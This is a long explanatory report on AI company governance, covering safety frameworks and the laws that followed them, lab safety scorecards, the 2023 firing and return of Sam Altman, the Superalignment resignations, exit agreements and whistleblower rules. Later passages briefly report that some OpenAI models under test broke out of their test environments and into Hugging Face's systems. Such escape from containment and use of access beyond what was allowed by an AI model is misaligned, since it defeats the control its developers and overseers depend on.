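The designs of the frameworks are better evidence of influence than their dates. OpenAI committed to testing its models at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of later improvements. The two companies are unlikely to have chosen the same unusual measure as Anthropic independently, and Google DeepMind also chose the same three-month interval. OpenAI also had Anthropic's approach in mind before it published its own policy. In October 2023 it said it was calling the forthcoming policy "risk-informed development" instead of "responsible scaling" because abilities could jump without an increase in scale.

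But others helped develop the approach. In May 2023, researchers led by Google DeepMind, with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, had proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and using the results to decide on training and release. ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tests models, had developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, helped Anthropic with its version and urged other laboratories to write their own. All three laboratories may have drawn on this shared work.

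The evaluators also had ties to OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC Evals' parent organisation, had left OpenAI in early 2021, at about the same time as Amodei's group. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, had also worked there. If the evaluators deserve the credit, former OpenAI staff still spread the idea, but they did not need to build a competing laboratory to do so.

Governments set the deadlines for AI labs to publish safety policies. Before its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading companies to publish theirs, and it listed "responsible capability scaling" first among its recommended practices. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team and the coming policy six days before the summit opened. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit began, and said the framework drew on the wider conversation about responsible capability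 scaling, the British government's term.

Anthropic's policy probably gave OpenAI a model to copy and a reason to hurry. For Google DeepMind, the summits look at least as important as Anthropic's policy, and for Meta and xAI they look more important. Still, officials can more easily ask every company for such a policy when one company has already written one.

Mistral and Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, both promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. But two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded that Z.ai had not published one and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

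### From company policy to law

Three sets of rules have since made it harder for AI companies to avoid writing safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, though they may need to publish only a summary. Meta refused to sign the code.

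California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is stricter about publication. Companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue at that rate.

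New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

Anthropic wrote in its review that the principles behind its policy and others like it "helped to inform" these rules. This modest claim is believable, because it was harder for the largest companies to call a requirement impossible when they already met it. Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53 before the governor signed it. But the law had other origins too. The governor had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 and appointed experts to advise on an alternative, who recommended more transparency.

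The laws preserve the least demanding part of the 2023 policy. They require companies to describe their thresholds and safeguards, but largely let companies choose the thresholds. In California, a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

The promise to stop, the most demanding part, has lasted less well. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

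### Anthropic and OpenAI on the scorecards

In his 2025 talk, Amodei described the years since the split as "almost a side-by-side experiment". Two scorecards that allow a rough comparison rank the labs in opposite orders.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published its latest index in July 2026. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

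| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

Anthropic came first overall, as it had in the previous edition, and led in every area except risk assessment, where the institute placed OpenAI slightly ahead. Its clearest advantage over OpenAI was in governance. Both companies got a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI, though Anthropic scored slightly higher. The experts criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements".

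A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02, so its fall from C+ to C since the last edition may mean very little. The panel also had some connection to OpenAI's disputes. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed during Musk's lawsuit, along with the institute itself. If one of the seven had marked OpenAI a full grade too low in every area, correcting this would raise its score by about 0.14, which is enough to restore the C+ but less than half of the gap with Anthropic.

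The other scorecard, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), tested companies against their own promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The paper scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric for each commitment.

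OpenAI scored highest at 83%, ahead of Anthropic, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

A company that protects its weights well without disclosing how would get no credit under this method, so the scores partly measure openness. The promises were also vague about which models they covered. The July version applied to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. Read literally, this let a company that stayed behind the leaders avoid the commitments.

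The rankings differ partly because the index also scores things the White House did not ask for, such as a company's legal structure, and Anthropic's lead is largest in governance. OpenAI did at least as well as Anthropic on the more ordinary promises that both labs made.

Neither scorecard can show whether founding Anthropic raised standards, because the two companies can influence each other, unlike the groups in a proper experiment. If the race to the top works, OpenAI copies Anthropic and the gap between them shrinks, so a small gap could mean either that Anthropic had a large influence or that the two were never very different. The scorecards also cannot show how OpenAI would have scored if Amodei's group had stayed.

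### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics object that another leading laboratory gives all the others a reason to hurry, whatever its safety policy, and that Anthropic's founders helped to start the race they warn about. At OpenAI, Amodei led the work on GPT-3, which was about a hundred times the scale of its predecessor and cost tens of millions of dollars. He then told investors that Anthropic could build cutting-edge models for a tenth of what others spent. By late 2026 the disagreement had become what Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, calls an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

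Anthropic's best evidence in its defence is its decision in 2022 to delay releasing its chatbot, Claude. The company had about 50 staff and a working version that summer, but some employees feared that a release would push other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots and test them less. Amodei held Claude back (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic*). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic did not formally introduce Claude until the following March. No rule required the delay, which Amodei puts at roughly six months and thinks had real commercial costs.

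Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude did not prevent the race, and the company may have contributed to it even while Claude was private. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before ChatGPT launched, and that the rivalry between the two companies was personal. If so, having a competitor run by former colleagues put pressure on OpenAI even though Claude had not been released. But OpenAI had its own reasons to launch a chatbot, and after ChatGPT's success Google would have hurried with or without Anthropic.

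Anthropic's main reply is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-minded developers among the leaders than to leave the field to others. Anthropic also argues that a laboratory needs its own advanced models to study their dangers and be taken seriously by governments. Amodei points to Anthropic's research on how models work internally, which the company funded and published for about four years before it had any commercial value.

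The answer depends largely on where Anthropic's money and staff would have gone otherwise. Mowshowitz reports that the company has raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing. If most of that investment would have gone to OpenAI and Google anyway, Anthropic did little to speed up AI development. That assumption seems reasonable for its first years, when it was small, but much less so now. In the company's October 2026 share filing, Mowshowitz also finds a plan to use AI to build better AI, a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if this fails, and no willingness to slow down alone. Anthropic's plan adds to the pressure on its competitors, even if it would prefer that they all slow down together.

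Anthropic has also copied OpenAI. When Big Technology asked OpenAI about Amodei's criticisms, a spokesperson replied that its decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become "standard across the industry, including at Anthropic". Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and an early investor in Anthropic, recalled that Amodei had promised to run a very small company. Schmidt said he had expected an interesting research laboratory, but "now it's a normal company".

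## What did the 2023 firing and return of Sam Altman do to OpenAI's board?

Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 partly because they did not trust its leaders. By November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors did not trust Sam Altman either and, unlike Amodei, they had the power to dismiss him. They did so on 17 November. Within five days, Altman was set to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

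### What the directors could legally do

In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also governed its capped-profit company. They owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors, and the independent directors held no shares. They did not have to consult anyone before firing Altman, even Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before the public did, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025).

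The directors were much harder to remove, because OpenAI's bylaws allowed only directors to elect or remove directors. Otherwise, only a judge or a state attorney general could force them out, according to a nonprofit lawyer cited in *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (Godoy, 2023). Some investors considered suing, but they had invested in a company that the nonprofit was entitled to control.

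Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever held three of the six seats. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. The independent directors were half of the board, so they needed Sutskever's vote to fire Altman.

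Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in October 2025. He said he waited because he did not think removal was feasible until several directors had left for unrelated reasons and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had the legal power to remove Altman all along, but it could use that power only because of which directors happened to leave.

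The independent directors had possible conflicts of interest of their own. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that arguably competed with OpenAI. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good, many of whose members worry about AI. Fan and Nguyen note that a funder linked to the movement also had ties to Anthropic. These connections are a reason to check the directors' account of Altman, but they don't make it false.

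### Five days in November

OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had dismissed Altman because he was not "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said hindered the directors in doing their job. The directors gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day, followed by three senior researchers.

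Over the weekend, investors and staff pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission.

The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders had left OpenAI in 2020 and would have returned to run it. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about the proposal. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea but recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

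On Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories, including Sutskever, called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to consider safety.

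Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff and other holders at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected no sale or a lower price. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put the purchase at up to $1 billion, possibly more. If current employees had sold $1 billion of shares in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. The signatures are therefore a poor measure of how many people thought Altman was honest.

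The directors were also losing the support of the executives they had appointed to replace Altman. Murati pushed for his return, and Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman and Brockman would get their jobs back but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, and D'Angelo would stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would become chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join the board.

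Fortune (2023) called this a more favourable board for Altman, and the staff letter had asked for Taylor by name. But Altman may not have got everything he wanted, since one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed and the new board promised an independent review.

### Honesty or safety?

The evidence about why OpenAI's directors fired Altman mostly concerns whether he was honest with them, rather than whether they thought a model was dangerous.

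Sutskever set out the case against Altman in a 52-page memo that the independent directors had requested. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo as a disappearing email. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, who would soon campaign for Altman's return. Sutskever also repeated a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked that executive about it. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the inexperienced board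 had rushed the process.

Sutskever did not withdraw the main accusation. At the trial in May 2026, he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His stake in OpenAI was then worth about $7 billion, so he had a financial reason not to damage the company, although he also ran a competitor.

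Toner's testimony was similar. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. She also cited his manipulation of board processes and complaints from two members of his management team. She first learned of ChatGPT's release after an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

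Toner also had a personal dispute with Altman. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner later alleged Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board.

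Altman rejected these accounts. He testified that he was honest and trustworthy, and he called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the board had offered little justification, according to Quartz (2026). Because of its finding on timing, the jury did not have to decide whom to believe.

WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired in December 2023, conducted the only formal investigation. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish their report, so the public has only the company's March 2024 summary.

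In that summary, WilmerHale blames the dismissal on a breakdown in trust, not on concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It criticises the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concludes that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board can have good reason to replace a chief executive without being obliged to. WilmerHale accepted that the directors had acted within their discretion and found that their public statement about Altman's candour had accurately described their reasons. The review therefore supports the old board's explanation of why it acted, but does not settle how much of what the directors believed about Altman was true.

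In the GPT-4 Turbo section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had opposed it. The accusation is weak evidence against Altman, but it illustrates why candour matters for safety. Part-time directors can't test models themselves, so they depend on managers to tell them about the risks.

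### What changed on the board

Some of the changes after Altman's return addressed this dependence. From December 2023, the team that tracked severe risks was supposed to send the board monthly reports, according to Gizmodo. In March 2024, OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and new board committees. On the same day, it returned Altman to the board and added three directors with experience running or advising large organisations.

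| Change | Oversight on paper | Independence from Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four directors who dismissed him leave | No new power | Weaker |
| Monthly reports on severe risks | Stronger | Stronger, if staff report candidly |
| Anonymous whistleblower hotline | Stronger | Stronger, if complaints reach directors |
| Conflict policy, guidelines and new committees | Stronger | Little direct effect |
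| Three more outside directors | More experience | Depends on whether they would overrule him |
| Altman rejoins the board | No new power | Weaker |

Altman and Taylor told staff in November 2023 that Microsoft would also have a non-voting observer on the board. The position let OpenAI's largest investor learn of the board's plans earlier, but Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, while regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

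A larger share of OpenAI's directors are now independent. Three of the board's six members were independent before Altman's dismissal, compared with seven of eight on the list that OpenAI later published. But this share does not measure whether directors would confront the chief executive, and the newer ones know that most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats.

In July 2026 OpenAI added the chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the company and the Foundation. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the choice to a possible stock-market listing. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that had opposed the restructuring, pointed out that both banks are prominent OpenAI customers.

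In September, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone who believes this is less likely than most directors to accept managers' reassurances.

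The board may still struggle to get its own information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the safety committee's chairman had testified that the committee formally delayed two models. It is unclear whether the committee knew about earlier containment failures before some of OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

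### Why legal control was not enough

Fan and Nguyen argue that the backlash from employees and investors left the board unable to act independently, and made it harder to impose safeguards later. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The directors control a legal entity, and through it the company's money, code and contracts.
2. The company is worth far less without the people who build its models, and the directors cannot make them stay.
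3. An employee who leaves alone loses colleagues and computing power. If nearly everyone moves to Microsoft together, they keep their colleagues, and Microsoft can supply the computing.
4. The directors must then either give in or control a nearly empty company, while its former staff do similar work for an owner with no duty to the nonprofit's mission.
5. Once this has happened, the chief executive has less reason to fear dismissal and later directors have less reason to attempt it.

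Investors strengthen employees' threat to leave by funding jobs for them elsewhere. In the terms of Klepper and Thompson's model of spin-offs, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff lowered the cost of leaving for hundreds of people at once.

A director's choice also depends on how likely the staff are to carry out their threat. Suppose a director thinks OpenAI is worth 100 to the mission under a new chief executive, 60 under Altman and 10 if most of the staff leave. If p is the chance that the staff stay, refusing to reinstate Altman is worth 100p + 10(1 − p), which exceeds 60 only if p is above about 56%. With 97% of employees threatening to leave, many directors would give in.

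The threat would not sway a director who would rather lose the company than leave it under Altman. If an empty OpenAI were worth 70 to the mission, refusing would be the better choice whatever the staff did. Toner's reported remark suggests she was at least willing to consider this. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but November 2023 was not one of them. He testified that he signed the staff letter to save the company.

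The invented figures cannot show whether the employees were bluffing. Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, and the directors were at first prepared to test the threat. But they weakened their own position by giving employees almost no evidence and choosing an interim chief executive who soon wanted Altman back. Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. A board with well-checked evidence and a successor whom employees trusted might have won.

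Attorneys general are less exposed to this kind of threat. Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff, but it could not simply take over assets that belonged to a charity. OpenAI's own directors would have struggled to impose the safety terms that the attorneys general won in 2025 if staff and investors had opposed them.

### Can laboratories govern themselves?

Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson in The Economist in May 2024, arguing that laboratories could not be trusted to govern themselves and that AI needed effective regulation. They cited Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, who by then included Sutskever, as evidence that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance was going badly. They also stood by Altman's dismissal, given the board's duty to provide independent oversight and protect OpenAI's mission.

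OpenAI's board had unusually strong legal powers, which made Altman's firing a demanding test of whether an AI lab can govern itself. Because those directors could not make the dismissal last, directors who answer to shareholders would probably find it harder to put safety ahead of profit. But this was a single case, and the directors handled it badly, so it is limited evidence about AI labs in general.

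Taylor and Summers replied within days. They cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not led to the dismissal, and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). Unlike Toner and McCauley, who had left the board, they knew how Altman was treating its new members. Sutskever, who had little reason to flatter them, later said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

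The new directors' impression that Altman was forthcoming is weak evidence that he was, because directors who are missing information often don't know it. He also had a strong reason to be more open with them, since the old board had dismissed him for a lack of candour. WilmerHale's finding did not address the complaint that the old board could not do its job without reliable information.

Taylor and Summers agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation, and said OpenAI had discussed it with government officials. The two pairs disagreed mainly about whether OpenAI's board could be trusted in the meantime.

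## What have resignations in protest changed?

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, resigned six months after Sam Altman returned to the company. Neither had a board seat by then, so the main way they could still influence OpenAI was to leave and say why. Other employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have since done the same. Some wanted their employer to delete a contract term, and others wanted the whole industry to slow down.

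### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The team had four years to work out how to align AI much more capable than people, meaning how to get it to pursue the goals its developers intend.

The words "to date" fixed the promised amount at its July 2023 level, while OpenAI kept buying chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power, promises 20 of them to safety research and then doubles its total every year. After four years it has 1,600 units, and the promised 20 are 1.25% of them.

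OpenAI also hadn't said how it would spread the computing power over the four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that people at the company had discussed several interpretations, including 20% every year, 5% a year, and very little until the final year. Fortune's sources said the team never came close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike followed within hours. Sutskever's friendly farewell gave the public little reason to read his exit as a protest. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was safe and beneficial. However, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) links his exit to disputes over how much priority safety should have. Leike openly criticized OpenAI on 17 May, writing that his team had sometimes struggled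 to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team that week and moved its remaining staff into other research groups. The resignations contributed to the closure, since they removed both of the team's leaders. The team's shortage of computing power came before the resignations and was one of Leike's reasons for leaving.

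The pledge survived in a looser form. In July 2024 a group of senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour it. He answered publicly on 1 August that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as the same commitment it had made a year earlier. The new version could be more generous, because it is no longer tied to OpenAI's 2023 computing resources. But "safety efforts" can include filtering a chatbot's rude answers, and no share is reserved for the problem the Superalignment team had worked on. Altman gave no figures that would let outsiders check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge.

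### What replaced the team

On 28 May 2024, two weeks after the resignations, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Its members were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, who was therefore helping to assess his own management. When the review ended in September, OpenAI made the committee permanent, gave it the power to delay a model's release, removed Altman and appointed Zico Kolter as chairman.

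The timing suggests that the resignations influenced OpenAI's decision to create the committee. But OpenAI did not mention them in its announcement, and said instead that it had begun training its next major model. The board had been adding committees since March, after the dispute over Altman's dismissal, so it might have created this one anyway. The committee gave directors more control over releases, but it did not address Leike's complaint that long-term research was short of resources.

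OpenAI went on to create and close several other safety groups:

- **Alignment research.** John Schulman took over much of Leike's responsibility in May 2024 and left for Anthropic in August.
- **AGI Readiness.** This team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI. OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned.
- **Mission Alignment.** OpenAI formed this small team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam and closed it in February 2026. Achiam became chief futurist and left in July 2026, according to iFanr (2026), a Chinese technology site.
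- **Safety and Security Committee.** It still exists. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has probably lasted because, unlike a research team that a manager can close, it no longer depends on OpenAI alone. The attorneys general of Delaware and California wrote the committee into the terms of the October 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI must notify them before it makes significant changes to its governance.

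The committee's survival does not show that it works well. Сизов reported that Kolter had not commented publicly by September 2026 on the incidents in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments. Those models were still in testing, and a committee that mainly decides on releases may learn of such problems late.

### How OpenAI kept former staff quiet

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a lifelong ban on criticising the company (a non-disparagement clause) and stopped them from revealing that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

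Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times put his stake at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up around 85% of his family's wealth.

OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat could still work. Someone with $1.7 million at stake who sees a one-in-ten chance of losing it faces an expected cost of $170,000 for speaking freely. If that person values the freedom at $100,000, signing is the better choice. Secrecy strengthened the threat, because departing employees could not easily talk to each other and learn that nobody had lost any equity.

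The departures of Sutskever and Leike made outsiders wonder why so few former employees said why they had left. On 17 May, three days after they left, Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement and reported Kokotajlo's refusal to sign it. The next day Altman confirmed that the documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity. He said that he had not known about it, that he was embarrassed, and that OpenAI was already correcting its paperwork.

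On 22 May Vox published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back equity. His signature made it harder for OpenAI to blame an oversight in its personnel department, though he may not have studied every clause. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees, releasing them from the non-disparagement clause unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. It also said that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement.

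This is one of the clearest cases of a protest changing an AI laboratory's written terms. OpenAI acted six days after the first Vox article, and Altman's apology addressed the provision Piper had exposed. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had not been enough by itself, since OpenAI kept the clause for about a month after he left. But it allowed him to describe the terms publicly, which most of those who had signed could not safely do. Leike's and Sutskever's departures then drew attention to the complaint, though neither of them had made it.

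OpenAI could still put pressure on former staff by limiting their share sales. Its shares were not publicly traded, so people could usually sell them only at sales the company organised. In June 2024 CNBC reported that former employees had been able to sell up to $2 million of shares at recent sales, compared with $10 million for current employees. OpenAI then said it would give both groups the same terms. Without that change, a critic could have kept their shares but been unable to sell many of them.

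### Anthropic changes its own agreements

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. On 30 June 2024 Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that Anthropic had asked employees to sign such clauses and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied within days that the company had never tied the clauses to vested equity but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States.

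McCandlish said that Anthropic had been removing the clauses since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He also said that people who had already signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In October 2024 the company added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's review began nine days after OpenAI released its former staff, so the OpenAI dispute is the most likely cause, although McCandlish did not attribute the review to it. Habryka's post got Anthropic to describe the change publicly, though the review was already under way. Public disclosure mattered because a former employee who doesn't know that a clause is void may go on obeying it.

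A scandal at another company prompted Anthropic to check its own contracts. No Anthropic founder had to resign for this to happen, and the check did little harm to Anthropic's business.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former AI laboratory employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked laboratories to accept four principles:

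1. Do not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that an employee has earned.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not punish employees who share confidential information publicly about risks after other channels have failed.

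OpenAI had met much of the first demand twelve days before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have caused that concession. It also already had a whistleblower hotline, announced in March, which covers part of the second demand. Later in 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute noted in its 2025 index that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI did so after the press exposed its exit agreements.

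The fourth principle was the hardest for a company to accept. Agreeing to it meant letting each employee judge when internal channels had failed and when a danger justified revealing confidential information. An employee might be wrong about the danger, or might publish details that helped a competitor or an attacker. But without the fourth principle, a company could satisfy the others by listening to employees' warnings, even if it never acted on them.

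### Whistleblowers in California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, gave some of these ideas legal force in January 2026. It bars the developers it covers from adopting or enforcing any rule or contract that stops certain employees from reporting serious dangers, and from retaliating against those who do.

A report qualifies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law's AI provisions, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

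The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform their directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

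The protection is narrower than the letter's signatories wanted. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't protect them if they tell a journalist or post on social media. A researcher who trains models and notices a danger may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law could still help if the company has broken some other law.

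The dispute at OpenAI probably strengthened the case for these provisions, but it did not start the legislative effort. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had introduced an earlier AI safety bill that also protected whistleblowers, SB 1047, in February 2024, before the public knew about the exit agreements. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee who had signed the letter, publicly criticised OpenAI for opposing that bill. The governor vetoed it, and in early 2025 Wiener proposed SB 53 with whistleblower protection as one of its main parts. By then he could cite OpenAI's exit agreements as an example of a leading laboratory using a contract to silence its staff.

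### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Public resignations continued but achieved less. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had moved because he thought Anthropic was more cautious, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Albert Hirschman's theory predicts that people will leave when somewhere better is available. Coxon had already moved to a lab he thought was better, and he concluded that it was not good enough either.

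He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that they had to reach superintelligence first because no one else would act responsibly. He did not think any company could responsibly build AI that surpassed humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

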